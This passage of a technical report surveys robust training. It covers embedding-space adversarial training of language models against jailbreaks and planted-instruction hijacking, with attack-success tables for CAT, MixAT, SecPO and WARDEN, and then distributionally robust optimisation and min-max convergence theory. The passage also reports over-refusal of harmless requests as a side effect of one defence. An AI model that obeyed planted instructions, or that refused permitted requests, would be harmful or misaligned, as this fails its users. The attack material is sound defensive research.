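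The attack loss in embedding space is neither a lower nor an upper bound on the loss under the worst text. Most perturbed vectors correspond to no actual text, so the attack may reach a higher loss than any wording could. It also misses wordings far from the original prompt, such as those with a long added passage. Fu and Wang prove that a larger radius ε in embedding space improves a bound on the error under attacks on the input itself, but only for simplified linear models on regression tasks.

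Measured results are good on average but uneven. In *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) retrained four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with CAT, an embedding-space method. They tested each model on 40 harmful requests and averaged the results over four kinds of attack. GCG, an automated search over text, was the strongest attack on the CAT-trained models.

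| Model | All attacks: undefended | All attacks: CAT | GCG: undefended | GCG: CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 85.6% | 7.5% | 77.5% | 22.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 85.0% | 10.0% | 87.5% | 32.5% |
| Llama-2-7B | 11.3% | 10.6% | 32.5% | 32.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.0% | 6.3% | 10.0% | 22.5% |

Embedding-space training helped a lot on the two models that were easy to attack, but didn't help the two that already had decent defences. The apparent harm to Llama-3 may be noise, since a single request accounts for 2.5 points and a publicly released CAT version of the same model scored 2.5% under GCG. MixAT, which adds some real text attacks to the embedding attacks, lowered GCG's success on Zephyr to zero. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues say it takes about as much compute to run as CAT.

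The shortcut works worse when the attack text is long compared with the prompt. In one task in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026), prompts have only 12 to 20 tokens and attacks add ten more. Attacks still succeeded 88% of the time against a model trained to withstand perturbations of its internal vectors. The paper's own method reduced this to 52%, and R2D2, an older method that trains on real text attacks, did best. A plausible reason, given in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026), is that such perturbations cover only straight-line directions close to the original vectors, while real attacks probably do not lie along them.

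For planted instructions, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, returned to searching over text but made it faster. By their account, text search had been so slow that nobody had reported success with adversarial training against this kind of attack. Their search tries 240 candidates for each training example and processes a whole batch concurrently. It takes 720 queries per example if each candidate needs one query to an attacking model, one to the model in training and one to a judge. With this search and a new loss function, they trained a 27-billion-parameter model that attackers with 800 attempts per task could hijack in 8.8% of tasks, compared with 78.8% for the previous best defended model.

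As with random restarts, making more attempts raises the chance of finding a failure. If each attempt on some task succeeded independently with probability 0.001, 240 attempts would expose the weakness 21% of the time and 800 attempts would expose it 55% of the time. An attacker who searches longer than the trainer did can therefore find failures that did not appear during training.

Chen and colleagues also released the attacks that their search found, so other developers can train on them without running a search. In Chen and colleagues' tests, this cut attack success by a factor of 2.5 to 22.5. Looking up attacks in a stored list takes the least compute of any approach to the inner problem, but the list holds inputs that were bad for an earlier model and may not include the worst input for the new weights.

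## Estimating the worst-case data distribution from mini-batches

The attacks so far change each input, and training then counts every example equally. In distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), the adversary changes how much each example counts. It leaves the images and labels alone and picks new probabilities q₁, …, q_N for the N training examples to make the average loss as high as possible:

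$$\min_\theta\;\max_{q\in U}\;\sum_{i=1}^N q_i\,L_i(\theta)$$

L_i is the loss on example i, and U is the set of probabilities the adversary may choose. A model trained this way has to do well on the part of the data it handles worst, such as a rare style of handwriting. (Sinha and colleagues' adversary can also move the inputs.) If U allowed any probabilities, the adversary would put all the probability on the worst example, which may just be mislabelled.

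### Three limits on the adversary

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) caps the probability of each example at 1/(αN), which is 1/α times its original value. The adversary gives this maximum to the αN examples with the highest loss and nothing to the rest, so CVaR is the mean of the αN highest losses. For four examples with losses 4, 2, 1 and 1 and α = 0.5, CVaR is (4 + 2)/2 = 3, while the ordinary average is 2.

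CVaR also bounds the average loss of any group that makes up at least a fraction α of the data, because the adversary could pick exactly that group. This holds even if the groups aren't known in advance.

The chi-square divergence measures how far q is from uniform:

$$D(q)=\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^N (Nq_i-1)^2$$

One version of chi-square training requires D(q) ≤ ρ. Another sets no limit but subtracts a penalty λD(q) from the adversary's objective. As long as no probability reaches zero, both maxima have simple formulas in terms of the mean loss and the variance σ² of the losses:

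$$\text{constraint: mean}+\sqrt{2\rho}\,\sigma,\qquad \text{penalty: mean}+\frac{\sigma^2}{2\lambda}$$

The four losses above have mean 2 and variance 1.5. With ρ = 0.1, the constrained maximum is 2.55. With λ = 2, the adversary chooses probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125, and the penalised maximum is 2.375.

Once we know the worst probabilities q*, the gradient is the sum of q*_i times the gradient of L_i. But q* depends on all N losses. We can't tell whether a loss of 2 is in the worst tenth without computing the others. An exact step on ImageNet, a set of 1.2 million labelled photographs, therefore needs 1.2 million losses. Ordinary training needs only one, because the gradient for a random example is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the average loss.

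### Solving the inner problem inside each batch

Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, analysed the obvious shortcut, which treats each mini-batch as if it were the whole dataset:

1. Draw n examples at random and compute their losses.
2. Find the worst allowed probabilities for these n examples. For CVaR, this means giving 1/(αn) to each of the αn highest losses.
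3. Take a gradient step on the loss weighted by these probabilities.

The estimated worst-case loss is too low on average. Averaging the probabilities from step 2 over all possible batches gives one distribution Q over the full data, and the average of the batch estimates equals the expected loss under Q. For CVaR, no example ever counts for more than 1/α times its usual share of a batch, so the same limit holds under Q. Q is therefore one of the distributions the adversary could have chosen on the full data, and its loss cannot exceed the true worst-case loss. The argument also works for the chi-square versions, because averaging cannot increase a squared deviation.

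The mini-batch estimate is low because the adversary has fewer examples to choose from. Taking a maximum often pushes an estimate upwards when the values are noisy, as with the larger of two noisy measurements, but here the losses are exact.

Suppose the loss is 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, and α = 0.1. The true CVaR is 1. In a batch of ten, the worst tenth is a single example, so the estimate is 1 if the batch contains any loss of 1 and 0 otherwise. The probability that it is 1 is 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65.

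| Batch size n | Expected estimate | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | −0.90 |
| 10 | 0.65 | −0.35 |
| 100 | 0.88 | −0.12 |
| 1,000 | 0.96 | −0.04 |

Averaging many small batches does not help. A thousand batches of ten average about 0.65, while one batch of 10,000 gives about 0.99 with the same number of losses.

Unlike an attack loss, the CVaR estimate from a single batch can also be too high. If a loss of 1 has probability 0.02, the true CVaR is 0.2, but any batch of ten that contains such a loss gives an estimate of 1.

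### How fast the bias shrinks

For losses between 0 and B, Levy and colleagues prove these limits on the bias, up to constant factors:

| Objective | Largest bias |
|---|---|
| CVaR | B/√(αn) |
| Chi-square constraint | B√((1 + ρ) log n / n) |
| Chi-square penalty | B²/(λn) |

The bound for CVaR depends on αn because only about αn of the n examples in a batch come from the worst α fraction. *The Privacy Price of Tail-Risk Learning* (2026) proves a similar result for learning as a whole. When choosing among finitely many models by CVaR, n examples are about as useful as αn examples would be when choosing by the ordinary average, and no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

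The penalty's faster rate follows from its formula. The batch mean is unbiased, but the batch variance is too low by σ²/n on average, so the bias is exactly σ²/(2λn) when no probability reaches zero. In the 0-or-1 example with λ = 1, the true objective is 0.145, and a batch of ten underestimates it by only 0.0045 on average.

Losses that take only two values are a bad case for CVaR. If the losses are spread out without large gaps, the bias shrinks as 1/n for all three objectives.

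*Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2026) reuses these results and adds a bound of Bρ/√n for an adversary limited by KL divergence, another measure of how much two distributions differ. This bound seems to need another assumption when ρ is large. Suppose the loss is 1 with probability e^(−10) and 0 otherwise, and ρ = 10. The adversary can then put all the probability on the loss of 1, so the true maximum is 1. A batch of 22,000 samples misses that loss 37% of the time, which makes the bias at least 0.37, but the bound allows only 0.07.

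### Multilevel Monte Carlo

Large batches reduce the bias but take more computation. Multilevel Monte Carlo gives the same average gradient as a large batch while usually drawing a small one. Levy and colleagues adapted it from an estimator by Jose Blanchet and Peter Glynn:

1. Draw a random level J, which is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, and so on. The highest level takes the remaining probability.
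2. Draw a batch of 2^J × n₀ examples, where n₀ is a small base size.
3. Compute the worst-case gradient on the first n₀ examples.
4. Compute the gradient on the whole batch, and subtract the average of the gradients on its two halves.
5. Divide this difference by the probability of J and add it to the gradient from step 3.

The difference in step 4 estimates how much the expected gradient changes when the batch size doubles. Dividing it by the probability of drawing that level compensates for how rarely the method draws it. The average correction therefore equals the total change in the expected gradient from batch size n₀ to the largest batch size.

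The same procedure works for the loss itself. In the 0-or-1 example, the expected estimate is 0.65 at batch size 10, 0.74 at 20, 0.81 at 40 and 0.87 at 80. With n₀ = 10 and three levels, multilevel Monte Carlo has the same expected estimate as a batch of 80 but draws only 40 examples on average. With ten levels, the largest batch is 10,240 examples and the average number drawn is 110.

The remaining bias is that of the largest batch and can be made very small, but the variance increases. Suppose J = 1, the first ten examples include two losses of 1, and the next ten include none. The whole batch has a CVaR of 1, and its halves have CVaRs of 1 and 0, which average 0.5, so the difference is 0.5. Dividing by 1/2 gives a correction of 1 and a final estimate of 2, although no loss exceeds 1. For CVaR, the average squared length of the gradient estimate can grow in proportion to 1 + log(n/n₀)/(αn₀),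 where n is the largest batch size. A larger n₀ limits this growth.

*Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses random batch sizes, but for the problem of balancing several rewards at once. With a plain batch, the gradient bias again shrinks only as one over the square root of the batch size. Random batch sizes reduce this bias while the average sample size grows only logarithmically.

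### How many gradients training needs

The table shows how many single-example gradients each method needs to get within τ of the lowest possible worst-case loss, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. Here d is the number of model weights.

| Method | CVaR | Chi-square constraint | Chi-square penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full batch | N/τ² | N/τ² | N/τ² |
| Full batch on a subsample | – | ρ²d/τ⁴ | – |
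| Dual | 1/(α²τ²) | – | 1/(λ²τ²) |
| Primal-dual | N/τ² | ρN/τ² | – |
| Mini-batch, without smoothness | 1/(ατ⁴) | ρ/τ⁴ | 1/(λτ³) |
| Multilevel Monte Carlo | 1/(ατ²) | ρ/τ³ | 1/(λτ²) |
| Lower bound for any method | 1/(ατ²) | ρ/τ² | 1/(λτ²) |

The dual method rewrites CVaR as a minimum over a threshold η:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}=\min_{\eta}\Big\{\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i=1}^N\max(0,\,L_i-\eta)\Big\}$$

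For the losses 4, 2, 1 and 1 with α = 0.5, the threshold η = 2 gives 2 + (2 + 0 + 0 + 0)/2 = 3, as before. With η fixed, the expression is an ordinary average, so its value on any mini-batch is an unbiased estimate. Training then adjusts η together with the model. But the factor 1/α magnifies the gradients, and the method needs 1/α² times as many gradient evaluations.

With α = 0.01, τ = 0.01 and 1.2 million examples, the formulas give about 12 billion gradients for the full-batch method, 100 million for the dual method and one million for multilevel Monte Carlo. The formulas omit constants, so these numbers are useful only for comparing the methods.

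The lower bounds hold for any algorithm that learns about the data by drawing random examples. For CVaR, the proof uses two data distributions that differ slightly in how often a bad loss occurs, with both frequencies close to α. Telling them apart takes about 1/(ατ²) examples. Multilevel Monte Carlo is therefore optimal for CVaR and the chi-square penalty, up to logarithmic factors, but a gap remains between the upper and lower bounds for the chi-square constraint. Applied directly to the constraint, the method has no useful variance bound, so Levy and colleagues train on the penalty and adjust λ along the way.

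A method that can return to the same N examples may beat these lower bounds. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Ball Oracle Acceleration* (2022) proves a rate of N/τ^(2/3) + √N/τ for fairly smooth losses. On 1.2 million examples with α = 0.1, this rate beats that of multilevel Monte Carlo only when τ is below about 0.00015, which is more accuracy than most training needs.

The upper bounds assume that the loss is convex in the model's weights, which is true for a linear classifier but not for a neural network. The results on bias and variance hold without this assumption. For smooth non-convex losses, *Non-convex Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021) guarantees only that its method reaches a point where the gradient is small, after about 1/τ⁴ gradient evaluations. *Large-Scale Non-convex Stochastic Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) also uses the dual form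 so that the work per step does not depend on N.

### Experiments on MNIST and ImageNet

Levy and colleagues trained linear classifiers on features from pretrained networks, which keeps the problem convex. Their digits dataset mixes 60,000 handwritten MNIST images with 600 typed digits, so the typed digits are a rare group. For ImageNet, they used all 1.2 million training images. The table gives the number of epochs needed to come within 2% of the best training objective.

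| Dataset and objective | n = 50 | n = 500 | n = 5,000 | Full batch | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, CVaR (α = 0.02) | 189 | 115 | 193 | 1,035 | 9.0 times |
| Digits, constraint (ρ = 1) | not reached | 74 | 60 | 570 | 9.5 times |
| Digits, penalty (λ = 0.05) | 107 | 104 | 131 | 1,680 | 16 times |
| ImageNet, CVaR (α = 0.1) | 10 | 9 | 9 | 245 | 27 times |
| ImageNet, constraint (ρ = 1) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 160 | 32 times |
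| ImageNet, penalty (λ = 0.4) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 180 | 36 times |

The savings in time are smaller, because large batches make better use of the hardware. For the ImageNet penalty, batches of 5,000 took 16.5 minutes, while the full-batch method took 380, about 23 times as long. Batches of ten took 850 minutes, even though they needed only seven epochs.

Plain mini-batches worked better than multilevel Monte Carlo in practice. With n₀ = 10, the multilevel method did not come within 2% for the penalty objective in the 300 epochs allowed for digits or the 30 allowed for ImageNet. Its extra variance forced smaller steps, and the bias it removed had done little harm.

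Surprisingly, training with small batches can end at nearly the right model, even though the theory guarantees almost nothing at these batch sizes. With α = 0.02 and n = 50, the batch CVaR is simply the largest loss in the batch. Levy and colleagues found that the bias was no smaller than predicted, and that small batches greatly underestimated the worst-case loss of the trained model. They tentatively suggest that training still works because the bias is about the same for all models. Subtracting a constant from the objective does not change which model minimizes it, so a nearly constant bias would have little effect on the model that training finds.

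This works less well when batches are very small. On the digits, batches of ten never came within 2% for the penalty, and the resulting models behaved more like ordinarily trained ones. The method becomes identical to ordinary training at n = 1.

DRO itself mostly improved the loss rather than accuracy. On digits, it cut the worst group's loss by 17.5 to 27% compared with ordinary training but raised that group's accuracy only slightly. On ImageNet, accuracy on the ten worst classes rose by about 4 points, but average accuracy fell by roughly 1 point and average loss rose by up to 10%.

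### Keeping running probabilities for examples

Primal-dual methods store a probability q_i for every example and update it during training, instead of solving the inner problem afresh for each batch. At each step, they draw a batch according to the current q and take an ordinary gradient step on the model. They then raise the probabilities of the drawn examples according to their losses and adjust q to keep it within U. Because q is fixed before the draw, the batch gives an unbiased gradient for that q. The error comes from q, which may be out of date. On ImageNet with batches of 500, uniform sampling would draw a given image only about once every 2,400 steps.

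In Levy and colleagues' comparison, the primal-dual method was faster than mini-batches on the digits and much slower on ImageNet. They attribute this to the number of examples that still had a high loss, which was fewer than 100 for the digits and more than 100,000 for ImageNet. The primal-dual method is also harder to tune. If the step size for q is too large, training usually settles on a worse model instead of visibly diverging.

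### Groups

There are far fewer running probabilities if the data come in m known groups, such as hospitals or languages. Group DRO minimises the highest average loss of any group. A common update makes each group's probability proportional to the exponential of its accumulated loss times a step size. If two groups have losses of 0.2 and 0.8 in both rounds and the step size is 1, their probabilities go from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.35 and 0.65 after one round, and to 0.23 and 0.77 after two.

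Taking the largest group average in each batch would give a bias opposite to CVaR's, because each average is noisy.

Earlier group methods drew either one example from every group per round or one example in total. Bai, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Flexible Sample Queries*, allow sampling from any number r of the m groups, and r may change from round to round. They choose one group according to the current probabilities and r − 1 others uniformly at random. To correct for the groups they did not sample, they divide each observed value by the probability of observing it. With m = 10 and r = 4, a group whose current probability is 0.1 is sampled with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 3/9 = 0.4. If its value is 0.6, the estimate is 1.5 when they sample it and 0 otherwise, which averages to 0.6. When r = 1, they add a small number to the denominator, which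 introduces a little bias but prevents very large estimates for rarely chosen groups.

With m groups and r examples per round, the error after t rounds is at most about √(m log m/(rt)), so doubling r halves the number of rounds needed to reach a target error τ. The total number of examples needed stays near m log m/τ² for any fixed r, which is almost the best possible. The proof requires each group's average loss to be convex.

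Two other recent papers study settings closer to neural networks. *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (2026) gives a guarantee for learning a single neuron, which is a non-convex problem, even when the labels may be arbitrarily wrong. *Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs* (2025) treats different attacks on the data as groups and samples the harder attacks more often, which combines the adversary that reweights the data with the one that alters inputs. If the groups are equal in size, the model's gradient needs no correction for this sampling, and only the loss used to update the sampling probabilities has to be divided by the group's probability.

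Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) also apply group DRO to the training of reasoning models in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*. They group maths problems by how often the model has recently solved them, keep a running average of each group's loss, and give more influence to groups where it is high. The share of test problems solved in at least one of eight attempts rose from 50.7% to 55.7% for the model with 1.7 billion parameters, from 56.3% to 63.7% for the one with 4 billion, and from 62.0% to 67.6% for the one with 8 billion. These figures are averages at each run's best checkpoint and don't show how the worst group performed. In a smaller test on one benchmark, accuracy on the worst group rose from 33.9% to 39.6%.

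### Reweighting attacks on language models

The tests of CAT, which trains language models against perturbed embeddings, came from Zhang and colleagues. Their own method, WARDEN, keeps the attacks of an existing method such as CAT but gives more weight to those that work best. For a batch of attack losses L₁, …, L_n, it minimises

$$\min_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda r+(\lambda+\kappa)\log\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{L_i/(\lambda+\kappa)}\Big\}$$

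Here r limits the KL divergence between the new probabilities and uniform ones, and κ is a small constant for numerical stability. Each example gets a probability proportional to e^(L_i/(λ+κ)). If four examples have losses of 1, 1, 1 and 3, the hardest one gets a probability of 71% when λ + κ is 1, and 29% when it is 10.

One version of WARDEN solves for the best λ in every batch, which is fast because λ is a single number. This mini-batch estimator understates the worst-case attack loss on average, for the same reason as with CVaR. The table shows results for this version. CAPO is another method of training on perturbed embeddings.

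| Model and base method | Attack success: base | Attack success: WARDEN | Harmless requests answered: base | Harmless requests answered: WARDEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, CAPO | 22.6% | 12.1% | 97.5% | 47.5% |
| Mistral-7B, CAPO | 44.1% | 20.6% | 97.5% | 95% |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 10.0% | 5.8% | 100% | 95% |
| Llama-2-7B, CAT | 10.6% | 6.5% | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, CAT | 6.3% | 4.5% | 100% | 100% |

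Attack success fell in every row, and it fell most where the base method had left the most failures. The improvement on Zephyr is much less attractive than it looks, because the model then failed more than half of the harmless requests. Both tests use only 40 requests, so the differences in the last two rows could be noise.

How WARDEN sets λ strongly affects robustness. On Mistral with CAPO, average attack success was 20.6% when WARDEN solved for λ in every batch, 36.9% when it learned λ gradually and 53.6% when it fixed λ at 5. The fixed version did worse than CAPO without reweighting. Too large a radius r also made the model less robust, probably because training then concentrated on a few examples.

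### Correcting a reported worst-case loss

A developer who logs the average batch CVaR during training will usually underestimate the true CVaR. In the 0-or-1 example with batches of ten, the logged average would be 0.65 when the model's true CVaR is 1. Computing CVaR once over the whole training set removes the batch bias, but the result is still optimistic for new data because the model was fitted to the training examples.

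The remedy is to compute the losses on n held-out examples that played no part in training, and then to add a margin for chance. Thomas and Learned-Miller (2019), in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk*, derived a suitable bound. Sort the held-out losses as Z₁ ≤ … ≤ Z_n, and let Z_{n+1} be the largest loss possible. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}\le Z_{n+1}-\frac1\alpha\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Z_{i+1}-Z_i)\max\Big(0,\;\frac in-s-(1-\alpha)\Big),\qquad s=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

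The bound moves a fraction s of the probability from the lowest losses to the largest possible loss. If every loss is 0 or 1 and a fraction p of the held-out losses are 1, the bound simplifies to the smaller of (p + s)/α and 1. For example, if p = 0.02 and α = 0.1, the held-out CVaR is 0.2. At 95% confidence, the bound is then 0.32 with 10,000 held-out examples and 0.59 with 1,000. With 100 it is 1, which is uninformative because no loss can exceed 1.

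An older bound by David Brown, restated in *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026), gives 0.34 and 0.65 for the two larger samples. Brown's bound can be better when α is very small. With α = 0.01, p = 0.002 and 10,000 examples, it gives 0.65, while the newer bound gives 1.

Both bounds need a known maximum loss. The logarithmic loss has no maximum, so a developer would have to cap it or use a result such as the one in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026), which replaces the maximum with an assumption about how heavy the tail of the loss distribution is.

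Choosing the best of several models on the held-out data would make the reported figure too low again. *Quantile Risk Control* (2022) avoids this with bounds that hold for all the candidates at once, and *Prompt Risk Control* (2023) uses such bounds to choose prompts for a language model. According to *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (2026), these bounds tend to overestimate the risk, which is safe but may lead to rejecting a good model.

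The corrected figure is a marginal guarantee, which here covers the worst fraction α of inputs and any group at least that large. It applies only to the measured loss. If the L_i are attack losses, the true figure could exceed the bound under a stronger attack. If they are certified losses, the bound holds against an adversary who reweights the data and alters each input within its perturbation set.

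## When stochastic min-max training converges

Every training method described so far estimates the worst case and then takes a noisy step on the weights. Whether these steps converge depends on the shape of the loss, both in the weights θ and in the variable v that the adversary controls. Let f(θ, v) denote the loss. The worst-case loss Φ(θ) is then the maximum of f(θ, v) over v.

### The convex-concave case

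Convergence theory is most complete when f is convex in θ and concave in v, because neither side then has a local optimum to get stuck in. The usual measure of progress at a pair (θ̂, v̂) is the gap

$$\max_v f(\hat\theta,v)\;-\;\min_\theta f(\theta,\hat v)$$

The gap is never negative, and Φ(θ̂) exceeds the lowest possible worst-case loss by at most this amount. With unbiased noisy gradients, the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of steps, so reducing it tenfold takes 100 times as many steps. Sinha and colleagues cite the 1/√T rate for their own method when the loss is convex in the weights.

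The guarantee usually applies to the average of all the points visited, because the last point can be far from the solution. For example, f(θ, v) = θv has its solution at (0, 0). If we start from (1, 0) and simultaneously descend on θ and ascend on v with steps of 0.1, the point circles the solution and moves slightly outwards each time. After 500 steps, the point is 12 times as far from the solution as at the start. The theory therefore uses smaller steps for longer runs and keeps both variables within a bounded set.

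Few robust training problems are convex-concave. Reweighting the training examples of a linear classifier is one, because its loss is convex in the weights and linear in the adversary's probabilities. Changing the pixels of an image is not, even for a linear classifier, because the logistic loss is convex in the change. (This does no harm there, since a formula gives the exact worst case.)

### Stationary points of the worst-case loss

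The loss of a deep network is not convex in its weights. If the inner problem has no helpful structure either, gradient methods can need exponentially many gradients to find even an approximate local solution of a smooth min-max problem, according to a proof cited in *Faster Single-loop Algorithms for Minimax Optimization without Strong Concavity* (Yang, Orvieto and colleagues, 2021).

Most convergence theorems therefore assume that the inner problem is well behaved, and guarantee only an approximately stationary point, where the gradient norm ‖∇Φ(θ)‖ is at most some small τ. (Most papers write ε for τ, but this report uses ε for the adversary's radius.) A stationary point can be a good minimum, a poor local minimum or a saddle point.

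When the inner maximum has a unique solution v* and f is smooth, the gradient of Φ is the gradient of f with v fixed at v*. Training can therefore find the worst-case input first and then take an ordinary gradient step on the loss there. If the attack stops short of v*, the step follows a slightly wrong gradient.

### Restarting the adversary or keeping it

Training can solve the inner problem afresh for each example, or keep v between steps and improve it a little each time. SGDA does the latter. The two approaches need different theory:

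| Training method | Adversary's variable | Closest theory |
|---|---|---|
| PGD attacks, Sinha and colleagues' method | Found afresh for each image | Descent with an approximate inner maximum |
| Free training | Kept while a batch repeats | Between the two |
| Running probabilities for examples or groups | Kept throughout training | SGDA |
| Certified losses | None, since a formula gives the bound | Ordinary stochastic gradient descent |

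Running true SGDA against pixel changes would require storing a separate perturbation for every training image. For CIFAR-10, that is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million numbers, and each perturbation would get an ascent step only when its image was sampled. Results about SGDA are therefore of little use for understanding PGD training, although papers on SGDA often give adversarial training as an application.

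Another option is to take several ascent steps on a stored v before each descent step. According to *Randomized Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent*, this works in practice, but theory offers no clear guidance on how many ascent steps to take. The paper's method draws the number at random, which simplifies the analysis.

### The Wasserstein penalty

Sinha and colleagues chose an adversary for which the inner problem is easy. Their adversary moves the whole data distribution, and pays for it. If moving an example from z₀ to z costs c(z, z₀), the Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the lowest average cost of turning one into the other. Instead of limiting this distance, they charge the adversary γ per unit of cost. The problem then splits into a separate one for each example:

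$$\varphi_\gamma(\theta;z_0)=\max_z\{\,\ell(\theta;z)-\gamma\,c(z,z_0)\,\}$$

Here ℓ(θ; z) is the loss at z. A higher price γ means a weaker adversary.

A large enough penalty weight γ also makes the inner problem strongly concave, meaning that it curves downwards everywhere at least as sharply as some fixed parabola. Suppose the loss curves upwards by at most L_zz, and the penalty is γ times half the squared distance. Subtracting the penalty lowers the curvature by γ, so if γ is larger than L_zz, the penalized loss curves downwards by at least γ − L_zz. It then has a single maximum, which gradient ascent approaches at a geometric rate.

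Suppose the loss is z², the example is z₀ = 1, and the adversary incurs a penalty of (γ/2)(z − 1)² for moving the example to z. With γ = 4, which exceeds the loss's curvature of 2, the adversary maximises z² − 2(z − 1)², which peaks at z = 2 with value 2. Gradient ascent with step size 0.25 goes from 1 to 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, halving its distance from the maximum at every step. With γ = 1, there is no maximum, because the loss grows faster than the penalty as z increases.

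The training algorithm has three steps:

1. Draw an example at random.
2. Starting from the unaltered example, use gradient ascent to find a point ẑ whose penalised loss is within e of the maximum.
3. Take one gradient step on the weights to reduce the loss at ẑ.

This resembles PGD training, except that a penalty replaces the box constraint and there is no random start. Sinha and colleagues report that training with 15 ascent steps took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training.

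### Gradient noise and inner error

Let F(θ) be the average of φ_γ over the data distribution. Sinha and colleagues prove that, with a suitable constant step size, the squared gradient of F averaged over T steps is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{8L_\varphi\Delta}{T}}\;+\;\frac{2L_{\theta z}^2}{\gamma-L_{zz}}\,e$$

The square-root term comes from gradient noise and shrinks as training goes on. It depends on the noise level σ, the gap Δ between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss, and the smoothness L_φ of the robust loss. The other term comes from stopping the attack early, and longer training does not reduce it. L_θz measures how strongly a change in the input affects the gradient with respect to the weights.

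If all the constants and γ − L_zz equal 1, then L_φ is 2 and the noise term is 0.04 after 10,000 steps. An inner error of 0.01 adds 0.02, which longer training does not reduce. If γ − L_zz drops to 0.1, L_φ rises to 11, the noise term to 0.09 and the inner term to 0.2. Strengthening the adversary by lowering γ therefore increases both terms, and the guarantee no longer holds when γ falls to L_zz.

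The inner error is fairly easy to reduce because ascent converges geometrically. In the example with z², three more ascent steps reduce the distance from the maximum by a factor of 8, while reducing the noise term by the same factor takes 64 times as many training steps.

### A bound on the worst-case population loss

Sinha and colleagues also bound the loss on new data, for an adversary who may shift the true distribution P₀ by a Wasserstein distance of up to ρ. With probability at least 1 − e^(−t) over the draw of n training examples,

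$$\max_{P:\,W(P,P_0)\le\rho}\mathbb E_P[\ell(\theta;Z)]\;\le\;\gamma\rho+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\varphi_\gamma(\theta;Z_i)+s_n(t)$$

The term γρ is the penalty γ multiplied by the adversary's budget ρ. The sum is the average penalised worst-case loss on the training examples, which the inner ascent computes. The last term, s_n(t), accounts for the training set being only a sample of the population.

For the single example at z₀ = 1 with a penalty weight of 4, the adversary moves the example to z = 2, a perturbation size of half of 1², or 0.5. With ρ = 0.5, the first two terms of the bound give 4 × 0.5 + 2 = 4, exactly the loss at z = 2. With ρ = 0.125, the same penalty weight gives 2.5, but the true worst case is 2.25. The bound is still valid but looser, because it is tightest when ρ equals the adversary's perturbation size.

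The sampling term is the weak point. For d weights it has the form

$$s_n(t)=b_1\sqrt{\frac{dK}{n}}+b_2K\sqrt{\frac tn}$$

where K bounds the loss and b₁ and b₂ are unspecified constants. With K = 1, t = 3 and the 60,000 MNIST training images, the second square root is 0.007. The first is 1.67 for a network with 166,406 weights, the size of MixTrain's small MNIST network. Unless b₁ is well below 1, this is larger than the largest possible loss, and the bound is useless. Sinha and colleagues plot their certificate close to the measured worst-case loss on synthetic data and MNIST, but the plots leave out s_n(t).

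Applying the same inequality to the test set avoids the sampling term, but the result bounds the average worst-case loss only for those images, not for new ones. One could also apply the inequality to a single image, where it would give an exact certificate if the inner problem were proven concave everywhere. Sinha and colleagues suggest checking the curvature at each training example, which provides evidence of concavity but doesn't prove it.

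### Smooth activations and small perturbations

The theorems assume a loss that is smooth in the input, which excludes ReLU networks. Sinha and colleagues instead used exponential linear units, which replace the ReLU's corner with a smooth curve. In a two-dimensional test where the true class boundary is a circle, their method learned a symmetric boundary with the smooth units and a lopsided one with ReLUs.

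The convergence guarantees also require a large penalty on perturbations, which weakens the adversary. In the main MNIST experiment, the theorem's assumption that the inner problem is strongly concave failed for 2% of the training images. With half the penalty, it failed for more than 10%. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that when the assumption fails, the method becomes a heuristic like other adversarial training. The method did better than PGD training against small perturbations and worse against large ones.

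In *MixTrain*, Wang and colleagues tested the method against larger perturbations. The table shows accuracy under PGD attack:

| Network | ε | Ordinary training | Sinha and colleagues | PGD training | MixTrain, one image per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small | 0.1 | 0.8% | 58.5% | 96.0% | 96.3% |
| MNIST, small | 0.3 | – | 0% | 89.3% | 87.3% |
| MNIST, large | 0.1 | 26.8% | 70.1% | 96.7% | 98.2% |
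| MNIST, large | 0.3 | – | 0.1% | did not converge | 89.4% |
| CIFAR-10, small | 0.0348 | 18.6% | 11.3% | 54.3% | 54.6% |
| CIFAR-10, large | 0.0348 | 14.3% | 13.7% | 63.6% | 63.5% |
| CIFAR-10, residual | 0.0348 | 22.6% | 17.7% | did not converge | 61.0% |

On all three CIFAR-10 networks, the method did slightly worse than ordinary training, and the verifier could not certify a single test image in any row. The test is harsh, because changing each of 784 pixels by 0.1 moves an image by a Euclidean distance of 2.8, and Wang and colleagues put the method's useful range at about 0.1. Still, the guarantee does not cover the perturbations that most work on robust training considers.

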